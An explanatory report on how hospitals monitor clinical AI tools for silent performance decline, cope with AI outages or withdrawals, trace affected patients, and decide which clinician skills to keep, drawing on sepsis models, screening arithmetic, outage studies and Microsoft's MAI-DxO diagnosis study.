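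The new version still needs local checking. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have to set it at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more patients with sepsis, and the screens would look normal. Even at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

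By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported the problem. Some may have had good reasons, but a hospital that had never tested the model on its own patients would have had little idea whether it worked badly there.

### A failure that leaves the AUC unchanged

*Validation is not enough* (2026) documents more recent failures in AI tools already in use at hospitals. One tool, which made about 1.24 million predictions for 105,000 patients, estimates whether an inpatient will need intensive care within 24 hours. Another predicts sepsis. The study found cases of "silent calibration failure", in which the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order of risk, but its estimates no longer matched how often patients deteriorated.

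For example, suppose four patients have true risks of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and a model that used to predict those figures now predicts half of each. It still ranks the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But if the ward gets an alert for any patient whose predicted risk is above 15%, it now gets one alert instead of two. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would miss this change.

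Some tools also became less accurate after staff changed how they worked, although the patients had not changed much. Hospitals risked finding out late because outcomes take time to confirm. The delay was typically one to three days for the intensive-care tool and three days to two weeks for the sepsis tool. The delay is much longer in cancer screening, where a cancer that the AI missed may not be found for two years.

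### How using the AI spoils the evidence

A hospital can check a warning tool by counting how often its warnings come true, but only until doctors start acting on them. If a sepsis alert leads a nurse to call a doctor, who gives antibiotics in time, the patient may never become seriously ill, and the correct warning will look like a false alarm in the records because no event followed it.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Out of 1,000 patients, 60 would deteriorate without early treatment. The AI flags 100 patients, including 50 of those 60, and early treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 50.

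| | If nobody acts on the warnings | If doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 83% | 67% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but it looks much worse in the hospital that uses it well. Bielick and colleagues cite a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which acting on a model's predictions made it look less valid over time. If the hospital then retrains the model on its own records, the model may learn to classify patients like those the doctors saved as low-risk. A manager who sees sensitivity fall from 83% to 67% can also mistake a real decline for the effect of good treatment.

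Clinicians' actions can also make a model look better than it is. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of the Epic model in 77,000 adult inpatients. Across predictions from every stage of the hospital stay, the model correctly picked out the higher-risk patient 87% of the time. But by the later stages, doctors had often begun to suspect sepsis and had ordered tests or treatment, which were in the records available to the model. The original Epic model even used antibiotics as an input, as Wong and colleagues point out. A score that rises after a doctor has prescribed antibiotics can be accurate without giving her any new information.

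Once every radiologist reads images with the AI tool's marks on the screen, their reports no longer give the hospital an independent reading to check the tool against.

Suppose 100 patients have cancer, and radiologists who can see the AI's output catch a quarter of the cancers it misses. If the AI finds 90, the radiologists find another 2.5 on average, so the hospital knows of 92.5 cancers and calculates the AI's sensitivity as 97%. If the AI's true sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the radiologists find another five on average, and the hospital calculates a sensitivity of 80 out of 85, or 94%. The hospital therefore measures a drop of about three percentage points when the true drop is ten. Some of the missed cancers will show up later when patients develop symptoms, but the delay will already have harmed those patients.

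If the AI works alone, even this flawed comparison is impossible. The UK paper *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal.

### How long it takes to be sure

Even with independent readings, a hospital needs a surprising amount of data to detect a decline. Suppose an AI tool used to find 90% of cancers and now finds 80%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. In statistical terms, this is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed cancers is:

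n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

Among 69 cancers, the hospital would expect the AI to miss about seven if it were still working properly and about 14 if its performance had declined. With far fewer cases, chance could easily account for the difference.

If five in every 1,000 examinations show cancer, collecting 69 cases takes about 13,800 independently checked examinations. A hospital that checks 5,000 a year would need nearly three years. The time depends heavily on the size of the fall:

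| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cancers needed | Examinations to check | Time at 5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 50,600 | 10 years |
| 80% | 69 | 13,800 | 2.8 years |
| 70% | 20 | 4,000 | 10 months |

A collapse in performance would therefore show up fairly soon, but a modest decline could go undetected for as long as the tool is in use. This delay matters most in a large programme that checks only a sample of examinations. If a hospital does 50,000 examinations a year and checks 5,000, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would mean about 62 extra missed cancers among the unchecked examinations before the hospital had the 69 cases it needed to detect the fall.

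This calculation is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that the check finds every cancer, but human readers miss some too, and they probably tend to miss the same faint ones as the AI. If the AI and the independent reader each find 80 of 100 cancers, and 72 of them are the same, the AI will appear to have found 90% (72 of the reader's 80), and the check will miss the whole decline. Waiting for missed cancers to cause symptoms would give a more accurate result but could add a couple of years. The test also produces false alarms, and a hospital that ran it on 20 tools that were all working properly should expect one to fail.

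Hospitals can collect enough cases much faster for common conditions. Michigan Medicine had about eight sepsis cases a day during the 2021 study, so it would have collected 69 in roughly nine days. A hospital of that size always had enough data to evaluate the Epic model, but somebody had to decide what counted as sepsis and then do the analysis.

### What hospitals actually monitor

Chang and colleagues report that 79% of US hospitals monitored at least some of their predictive AI models in 2024, and 58% monitored most or all of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves only about 3% who said they monitored none. The respondent was typically the chief information officer. If even that person doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models, a warning from the wards seems unlikely to reach the right person.

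These figures may be too favourable. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and although the researchers weighted the results to allow for this, hospitals that monitor their AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey also set no minimum standard for monitoring. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), staff who work on hospital AI described mostly ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything"; the centre then began annual checks. A hospital that checks once a year could be counted in the survey as monitoring its AI, even though a model that failed soon after a check could stay in use for nearly a year.

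Chang and colleagues report that 74% of hospitals made more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. They compare this to banking, where several layers of staff check the same financial models. Sharing responsibility could work well if each group has a definite job, but it could also lead each group to assume that another is checking.

Some hospitals may not know whom to ask about a fault. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Hospitals may have answered the question differently in the second year, since the jump is so large, but 16.8% is still a large share.

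All these figures concern predictive AI. The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks hospitals separately about monitoring generative AI, where it is less clear what to measure. Scientific American quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, saying there is no standard for comparing the output of ambient scribes. It also describes a tool for finding genetics papers that gave different results when staff at Mass General Brigham asked it the same question several times. A changed answer from such a tool does not show that it has started to fail.

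Hospitals' safety leaders seem unsure how often AI goes wrong. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports a survey of 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance by ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether errors had occurred. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These percentages depend on people noticing errors, so they don't measure how often AI makes them. A hospital with good monitoring might well report more errors than one with none.

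In August 2026, ECRI expanded its confidential Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving clinical AI. This could help reveal patterns of faults that no single hospital would recognise. For example, if three hospitals report odd sepsis scores in the week after the same software update, ECRI can connect the reports. But somebody has to notice a problem before reporting it, so a reporting network would probably not have found the missing lead reminders at the Brigham. Adverse-event reports are also likely to be insufficient alone, according to the chest X-ray paper, because people report so few problems with medical devices.

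### Who can afford to look

Some checks take little time. At about a minute per mammogram, the figure from the Norwegian staffing study, a radiologist would need around 83 hours a year, or about two working weeks, for 5,000 independent readings, plus about an hour for each extra woman recalled for assessment. These readings would provide the only direct evidence of what the AI misses. Checking a sepsis model takes longer per case, because somebody may have to go through a patient's whole record to decide whether and when sepsis began.

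Evaluating a complex model can take far more work. Stanford's audit of two models took 115 hours. A Yale study described in Scientific American used a supercomputer for several days to compare six systems for predicting deterioration, and found huge differences between them. Robert Califf, as commissioner of the FDA, said he did not believe that a single US health system was capable of validating an AI algorithm in clinical use. He may have been exaggerating, given what the Michigan researchers had managed, but most hospitals do not have a comparable research group.

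Poorer hospitals are less likely to check how well their AI tools work. Bielick and colleagues cite a study of 2,425 US hospitals in which 61% of those using predictive models tested the models' accuracy on their own patients. Rates were lower in rural hospitals, critical access hospitals (small, remote ones), and hospitals serving deprived areas. They argue that if a hospital can't afford to evaluate a tool safely, we should ask whether it ought to have the tool. They also want suppliers to provide ready-made testing software and public money to support local evaluation. Refusing the tool has a drawback too, since these hospitals often have the fewest specialists.

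Small hospitals also have too few patients, so money alone would not solve their problem. A hospital that does 1,000 screening examinations a year would need almost 14 years to collect the 69 cancers in the example above. Fourteen such hospitals could collect that many in a year if they used the same tool and pooled their results. Pooling would reveal a bad update that affected all of them, but it could easily hide a fault at one hospital, such as a changed laboratory code.

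Automated monitoring can help with local faults of that kind. Software can track how many alerts a tool produces each day, how its scores are distributed, and how often an input is missing, without waiting for patient outcomes. The failure of the lead alert at the Brigham would have been easy to catch because the hospital normally got roughly 200 of these alerts a day and then got none. The failure of the amiodarone alert would have been harder to catch because the number of alerts declined gradually over years.

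*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes current monitoring as largely manual, reactive and dependent on knowing the right answers. It explores a federated service for radiology, in which hospitals keep their own patient data and share only summaries. Small hospitals could then benefit from a common system. The study is a feasibility test on a computer, so it does not show that such a service catches failures in working hospitals.

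Monitoring software can also miss failures. If staff change how they work, so that the same blood results now mean something different for the patient, the inputs and the number of alerts might both look normal while the predictions get worse. When an automated monitor raises an alarm, a person has to work out whether the tool has failed, the patients have changed, or the monitor is wrong. "How many more people are we going to need?" asked Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, who doubts that hospitals can keep adding layers of monitoring.

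## What happens when the AI stops or has to be stopped?

When a clinical AI tool stops suddenly, staff have to do its work by hand until it comes back. Hospitals have some experience of this from other software failures, which usually last hours, though long ones seem to be dangerous for the sickest patients. A hospital that stops a tool it no longer trusts has a harder job, because it also has to find the patients already affected by the tool's errors.

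A supplier can also take the decision out of the hospital's hands by withdrawing a model or replacing it with a new version. The response should differ in each case:

| | Outage | Supplier changes or withdraws the model | Hospital stops a tool it no longer trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Users, or the supplier's monitoring | The supplier knows beforehand; the hospital may not | Staff with a complaint, or someone checking the results |
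| Who decides | Nobody decides to stop; someone declares downtime | The supplier | Whoever has the authority, if staff know who that is |
| How users find out | An error message or a blank screen | A notice that may never reach the ward | The hospital tells every shift |
| What replaces the tool | Manual work for hours or days | A new version, another product or manual work, permanently | Manual work until the investigation ends |
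| Which patients to trace | Those treated or kept waiting during the outage | Those seen since the change, if it made the tool worse | Everyone exposed since the fault began, which may be hard to date |

Most of the evidence concerns outages, and mainly outages of software other than AI.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects computers in large organisations. Windows computers that installed the update crashed. The repair did not work over the internet, so someone had to go to each machine.

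Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals from the outside. They were already running a system to detect ransomware attacks. Every three hours, it sent signals to hospitals' internet addresses and counted how many responded. The researchers recorded a disruption if the count fell at least two standard deviations below its normal level over the previous two weeks. Every two and a half hours, a separate program checked the connections through which hospitals' record systems share data with other software.

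Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a disruption immediately after the update. Researchers tried to identify what each of the 1,098 affected services was for. They classed 239 (22%) as directly patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and opening patients' records. Another 169 helped to run the hospital, for example by managing staff rotas. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

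Most of the disruptions were short. The paper reports that 58.1% of services recovered within six hours and 7.8% were down for more than 48. But those percentages are based on counts of 321 and 43, which imply a total of about 550, so the percentages probably describe the 553 hospitals that the address scans detected, not the 1,098 services. The record-system connections that failed were down for a median of 5.1 hours.

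Even a short outage can disrupt a lot of care. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, cancelled all its non-urgent visits on the Friday of a global IT outage but kept emergency care open, according to TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments*.

The scans could not show what happened to patients. An address that does not respond suggests that a service is down, but staff may have had another way to reach it. All the hospitals used Epic's record system, so they do not represent American hospitals as a whole. The scans are also poor at detecting services that run in the cloud, as many AI tools do, so they might miss an AI outage.

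### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The best evidence on how outages affect patients comes from ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked attacks on US hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that patient numbers fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%.

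An earlier working paper from the same study, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and shows how uncertain the death figure is. Compared with other hospitals in the same state, the death rate at attacked hospitals rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, which just missed statistical significance. Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points, or 36%, which would mean about one extra death for every 83 patients.

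The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died in hospital may otherwise have died soon after leaving. The rise in hospital deaths was larger in the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, which is consistent with the disruption itself causing harm.

In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 316 harms from 59 published studies and 184 Reddit posts. The patients most at risk included people with emergencies such as strokes, where minutes matter, and people with conditions such as cancer or diabetes who depended on digital systems for treatment that could not safely wait. Because these are reports of harm, we cannot use them to estimate how often it happens. Straw and colleagues also point out that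 an attack can disable the system staff use to report incidents, which makes it harder to trace the patients afterwards.

None of this evidence measures what happens when a hospital loses AI. Ransomware can take away records, scans and drug systems all at once, but a hospital that loses its sepsis score still has the patient's blood results. A typical AI outage today would probably cause far fewer deaths than these figures suggest.

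They could also give false comfort about the future. Staff in those hospitals lost information, but most had learnt their jobs without AI and still knew how to do them. A hospital whose radiologists no longer read scans without AI, or that has cut its number of radiologists, might be unable to read its scans in time even with every record intact.

### Outages of AI tools

Little seems to have been published about outages of clinical AI itself. The most detailed accounts are status notices that suppliers write for their customers, which do not cover the effects on patients.

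On 12 February 2026, Microsoft's ambient scribes, DAX Copilot and Dragon Copilot, had trouble turning recordings into notes. Pingoru's *Nuance incident* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's notices, traces the problem to a recent change in Azure OpenAI, the service that runs the language models behind the scribes. The outage was global, and engineers ended it by reversing the change. The log begins at 13:30 UTC, and new notes were reported back to normal at 22:12, a period covering roughly the working day on the US East Coast. The log does not record how many clinicians lost notes or for how long.

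Engineers still had to reprocess the consultations that clinicians had recorded during the outage. They had done about 90% by the next afternoon, and Microsoft closed the incident on 17 February.

A doctor with a dozen missing notes could type them from memory that evening or wait for the AI's drafts. If she waited, she would check them a day later, when she was less likely to remember that a patient had mentioned a second tablet. A patient who went to an emergency department that night might be seen before the note was available. The doctor could still list every affected patient, because she would know which notes were missing.

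Pingoru's *Nuance Outage History* (2026) lists 26 incidents involving the scribes and related products between April and early November 2026. Some were minor or not outages, such as a fault on the support phone line. On 28 August, a power problem hit a US data centre and Microsoft switched to its backup, but the problems continued. Doctors who used the scribe inside Epic still received drafts, but those who used the separate app could not open theirs for part of the time.

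Suppliers are not always the first to notice a failure. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's language-model services and found that automatic monitoring had detected about 74%. Presumably a person had to spot most of the rest. Many of the incidents were time-outs and similar breakdowns, and alarms for those would not detect a note that arrived on time but left out an allergy.

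### When the supplier changes the model

The February outage began with a change to a service that hospitals did not buy directly, and everyone found out because the notes stopped. If the same change had instead made the scribes slightly more likely to omit an allergy, doctors would have kept receiving fluent drafts, and the hospitals might never have learnt about the change.

Planned updates need checking too, even when they are improvements. When a hospital moves to the new Epic sepsis model, for example, an alert threshold that worked for the old version could produce far too many or far too few alerts.

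A hospital investigating a suspect update needs to know when it happened. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends recording the product version with every AI error or near miss. If complaints about missing allergies cluster after version 4 arrived, the hospital knows which update to investigate and the date from which to start checking patients. The recommendation is sensible, but according to the paper, nobody has tested whether it and the accompanying measures reduce harm.

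Withdrawal of an AI tool is permanent, unlike an outage. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, a study of plans to let AI read screening mammograms on its own, lists system shutdowns and the end of a product's technical life as risks that could delay diagnoses. Radiologists can cover a two-day outage with overtime, but not a permanent loss, particularly if the programme has cut its reading staff and now needs up to 1.79 times their capacity. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital probably can't keep using the old version.

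*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British financial firms, says that a firm that replaces fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model may need to keep the old rules up to date as a fallback. Hospitals could do the same with the simple criteria they used for sepsis before they had AI scores, which are based on signs such as temperature and heart rate. These criteria are crude, but a nurse can apply them without the supplier's help if the hospital has kept them in use or at least in the training.

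### How Michigan paused its sepsis alerts

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan's health system paused the old Epic sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first covid-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many.

The model may have become less accurate because the patients had changed. But according to the paper, even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. A hospital can therefore pause a model if it judges that the alerts are doing more harm than good at the time, without first proving that the model is broken.

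As at the Brigham, users complained about excess alerts, but the many sepsis cases the model missed were much harder for them to notice. Pausing the alerts probably did little harm, because the model had seldom found a patient with sepsis whom doctors were not already treating.

Users need to know when the AI is paused. A nurse who comes back from a week's leave and sees no alerts may conclude that none of her patients is at high risk. An email to managers won't reach her in time. The safest approach is to put a notice where the alert would have appeared and to mention the pause at every handover until everyone has heard.

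Stopping an image-reading tool is much more disruptive, so managers will be tempted to wait for proof. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes deciding the triggers in advance, such as one serious error caused by the system or an error rate above a set limit. This seems better than first debating them during a crisis. The triggers should probably depend on the fallback, though. A ward can pause a weak sepsis alert on a suspicion, but a screening programme with too few radiologists could do more harm by stopping than by carrying on for a week while it investigates. A programme with enough staff can also keep the AI running and add independent readings, which protects patients while showing whether the suspicion is right.

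### Finding the patients already affected

An outage has a known start and end, so staff can list the patients it affected, but after a silent failure they first have to work out when the fault began. The Brigham researchers needed old backup tapes to find out when their lead-screening reminders had stopped.

Even when a programme knows the date its AI began to fail, tracing the affected patients can take a lot of work. Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women a year and discovers that for the past six months its AI has caught 80% of cancers instead of 90%. If five women in every 1,000 have cancer, the AI has missed 25 cancers among the 25,000 women screened in that time, about 12 more than it would have missed at 90%. Radiologists may have caught some of them already. To find the rest, they would have to reread every mammogram the AI cleared, which would be nearly all 25,000. At a minute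 each, that would take about 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks for one person.

The same radiologists would also have to take over the AI's share of new mammograms. A plan that covers only keeping the clinic open would leave nobody to do the rereading. The programme could start with women at higher risk, or with those whose mammograms the AI had scored just below its cut-off. But if the AI was badly faulty, its scores may be a poor guide to whom to check first.

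### Why neighbouring hospitals may not be able to help

When one hospital fails, others nearby can usually take its patients. McGlave and colleagues found that emergency visits across the wider area did not fall during ransomware attacks, so neighbouring hospitals must have taken nearly all the patients the attacked hospital lost. The researchers found no rise in deaths at those neighbouring hospitals. Rahi Abouk, an economist who studied eight attacks on 15 California hospitals, says in Healthcare Brew's *Study when one hospital is hacked others are hurt too* (2024) that attacked hospitals should warn others nearby to expect extra patients.

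This only works if the neighbours' own systems are running. The CrowdStrike update disrupted a third of the hospitals in the study at once, and clinical AI could also fail at many hospitals at once because so many share suppliers. Wong and colleagues write that hundreds of US hospitals use the current Epic sepsis model. Abridge, which makes an ambient scribe, says it has about 300 health system customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge expands AI decision support to more clinicians*.

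A hospital that buys AI tools from different companies could still lose them all at once if they run on the same language model. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a financial firm whose customer assistant, office tools and document checker all depend on one outside provider. In a hospital, the tools affected could include the scribe, chart summaries and patient chatbot.

Breast screening shows how much it matters whether hospitals use the same AI. In an illustrative case, five programmes of equal size have each cut their reading staff to match a 44% saving in reading work from AI. If one loses its AI, it can still give two human readings to 56% of its women. The other four, with their AI still working, could take on the rest by doing about 11% more reading each. If all five use the same product and lose it together, each needs 79% more reading capacity and none can help the others.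 A backup plan that relies on a neighbouring hospital should therefore name the AI that hospital uses.

When hospitals share a model, a silent failure is also harder to spot. If a bad update makes the model miss more cancers everywhere, two hospitals that compare their results will find them reassuringly similar. A local fault would affect only one of them, so the comparison could reveal it.

One advantage of shared systems is that a supplier can sometimes repair them all at once. Microsoft's engineers restored the scribes in February by reversing a central change, whereas the CrowdStrike repair required someone to visit each computer. Hospitals that share a model can also warn each other about faults. A hospital that pauses a tool because it suspects a fault should probably tell the other users before it finishes investigating.

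### What ECRI advises

ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) lists the misuse of AI chatbots first and being unprepared for a "digital darkness" event second. Such an event is a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information. The ranking is ECRI's judgement of what deserves attention, taking account of severity, frequency and preventability, so it does not mean that outages cause the second-most harm.

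ECRI recommends procedures for working without the systems, reliable backups, quick recovery, and drills. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* adds that hospitals should establish who does what in an outage, how decisions reach senior staff, and how long each supplier expects to take to restore its service. It also recommends that exercises include long outages and partial failures.

Partial failures are the most useful of these to rehearse for AI. In a full blackout, everyone knows to switch to paper, but if only the sepsis score disappears from the record system, staff have to work out which part of their routine depended on it. However, ECRI's advice is aimed at visible losses. For a silent failure, a hospital also needs someone with the authority to start the downtime procedure while every screen still looks normal.

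## If AI outperforms clinicians, which human skills still matter?

Some clinical skills will stop mattering once AI does the work better, and hospitals would waste money trying to preserve them. Others will still matter even if the AI is better than any clinician, because hospitals need them to detect and respond to the AI's failures. The number of people who need each skill also varies. A hospital may want every nurse to be able to spot a patient who is getting worse, but need only a few radiologists who can read scans without AI.

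### The case for letting skills go

Medicine has dropped many skills without harm. Until the 1970s, doctors looked for brain tumours by draining the fluid around the brain, replacing it with air and taking X-rays. This procedure gave patients terrible headaches. CT scanning made it obsolete, and nobody thinks hospitals should keep practising it as a backup for scanner failures.

Nabil Chehade's example of keyhole surgery is a closer comparison, because the ability to open the abdomen was the backup if the new method failed. As keyhole techniques improved, surgeons could also use them for many of the problems that had once required that backup.

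Chehade says in Tanner, though, that people will find such solutions but have to work towards them. Some patients still need open abdominal surgery, so hospitals need some surgeons who can do it well.

Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, notes in Lenharo that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way. Most drivers seem happy with that trade. Rinta-Kahila thinks generative AI is different because it automates thinking and interpretation, which people long considered uniquely human. But if an AI interprets symptoms better than a doctor, patients have good reason to prefer the AI.

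### Microsoft's diagnosis study

On 22 October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnoses patients step by step. The company announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

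*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the doctor or the AI orders a test that the real patient never had, the model makes up a plausible result, because a missing result would hint that the test was a wrong choice. Another model marks the diagnosis and counts it as right if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

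MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, while another looks for evidence against the leading candidate. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, the same language model attributed the illness to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and diagnosed the case correctly for $795.

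The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They worked alone, and the study did not include specialist teams. In the earlier version, 17 of the 21 doctors worked in primary care, where they would normally refer patients this hard to diagnose. Specialists would presumably have done better, but most patients see a generalist first. None of the patients in the hard cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

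Another 2026 study in *Science* used real patients' charts. M3 Global Research reports that Harvard researchers tested OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview on cases that included 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. In early emergency cases, the model reached the right diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for doctors, according to a *Science* news report quoted by Human Progress. Newer models would probably do better.

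The AI did not talk to or examine a patient in either study. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, criticises older multiple-choice tests in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His simulation is more realistic, but it still answers questions in clinical language. It doesn't require anyone to get a coherent story from a frightened patient, notice that he looks greyer than an hour ago, or feel that his abdomen has gone rigid.

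There is currently much stronger evidence that AI can replace a doctor's reasoning about findings than that it can replace the person who collects them. Microsoft's next study, at a Boston hospital, should help test whether AI can also collect findings. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who examine the same patients independently.

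### What a hospital still needs people for

Even if MAI-DxO did as well with real patients, it would get about one diagnosis in five wrong, and it would sometimes be unavailable. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asks in Tanner, "what are the skills that we need to retain?" The answer depends on what the hospital wants the skill for:

| Purpose | Example | Who needs the skill |
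|---|---|---|
| Judging the AI | Deciding whether a "normal" scan really is normal | Clinicians who must approve the output |
| Covering its absence | Reading every scan on the day's list without AI | Enough people for every shift |
| Handling unusual patients | Seeing that a treatment plan does not suit a patient's anatomy | Everyone who treats patients, with a few specialists to take over |
| Producing data to correct it | Reading a sample of scans without seeing the AI's output | A few very good readers |

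Judging an answer can take less skill than producing it. If the AI suggests a rare infection that a doctor has never seen, she can order the test that confirms it. But if it labels a scan normal, she can't check without searching the scan herself, which takes the same skill as reading it without AI. Human skill is therefore hardest to give up where AI is used to rule out conditions. If developers built tools that were safe to use without a reviewer, as Price proposes, fewer clinicians would need this skill, but the experts who audited the tools would still need it.

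Health systems need many more people to do the AI's work when it is switched off than to check the AI while it is running. Suppose a breast screening programme sees 50,000 women a year. To audit the AI, radiologists could independently read 5,000 of the mammograms. At a minute each, this would take about 83 hours, which two or three radiologists could share. Without the AI, two people would have to read every mammogram, which would take nearly 1,700 hours. This requires the same skill as the audit but 20 times as much reading. A programme that keeps only enough readers for the audit would know when to switch the AI off but would have too few to replace it.

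In Microsoft's results, MAI-DxO led the doctors by 47 percentage points on the very hard cases and by 33 on the more typical ones. This suggests the opposite of the common claim that AI will handle routine patients and leave the difficult ones to doctors. Rare diseases may be what AI handles best, because its training data covers far more diseases than any doctor has seen.

Patients are more likely to need a human when the AI lacks information about them. A woman who can hardly walk and lives up several flights of stairs may have a common illness, but software will send her home if the stairs aren't in her record. Her nurse needs to talk to her, notice what is missing from the record and get someone to change the plan, which doesn't require exceptional diagnostic skill.

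Developers also need people to provide the right answers they use to correct the AI. If the radiologists who label the scans have already seen the AI's output, some of its mistakes will end up in the labels. A few people who work independently of the AI can prevent this, but they have to be skilled, because an AI trained on poor labels learns their errors.

### Why backup skills fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained why people make a worse backup than managers expect. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. An operator who watches an automatic process all day gets little practice at running it, yet he needs more skill than usual when he has to step in, because something has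 probably already gone wrong.

Bainbridge also saw that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had first learnt to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Hospitals are in a similar position as long as most of their senior doctors trained without AI. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

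Bainbridge's argument is strongest where one person has to take over immediately, as an anaesthetist might. It is weaker in radiology, where a department can often postpone a scan or send it to a radiologist elsewhere. She also assumed that the hardest tasks would be left to people because machines could not do them, and MAI-DxO is a counterexample. But her point about practice holds even if AI can do those tasks, since a doctor who never works without it will be out of practice when it is unavailable.

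### What happened to pilots

Airline pilots are a good test of which human skills still matter because they spend most of a flight supervising the autopilot. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of the findings, automation leaves pilots' handling of the controls largely intact, but it lets their minds wander and weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

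If medicine follows this pattern, doctors who get used to AI would keep their manual skills longer than the habit of asking what else could be wrong. An endoscopist might steer the camera as well as ever but search less carefully, which is one possible explanation for the Polish colonoscopy results.

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines that flight data showed an increase in handling errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued similar advice that year. Airlines did not have to follow either recommendation. Casner's results suggest that pilots also need to practise diagnosing failures.

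Hospitals can't simply copy the way pilots maintain their skills by flying without autopilot. A pilot who flies by hand in calm weather adds little risk for her passengers and finds out at once if she has drifted off course. A radiologist who practises without AI on real mammograms may read them less accurately, and she could wait two years to learn what she missed. Autopilots also usually sound an alarm when they disconnect, whereas a clinical AI tool may fail without warning.

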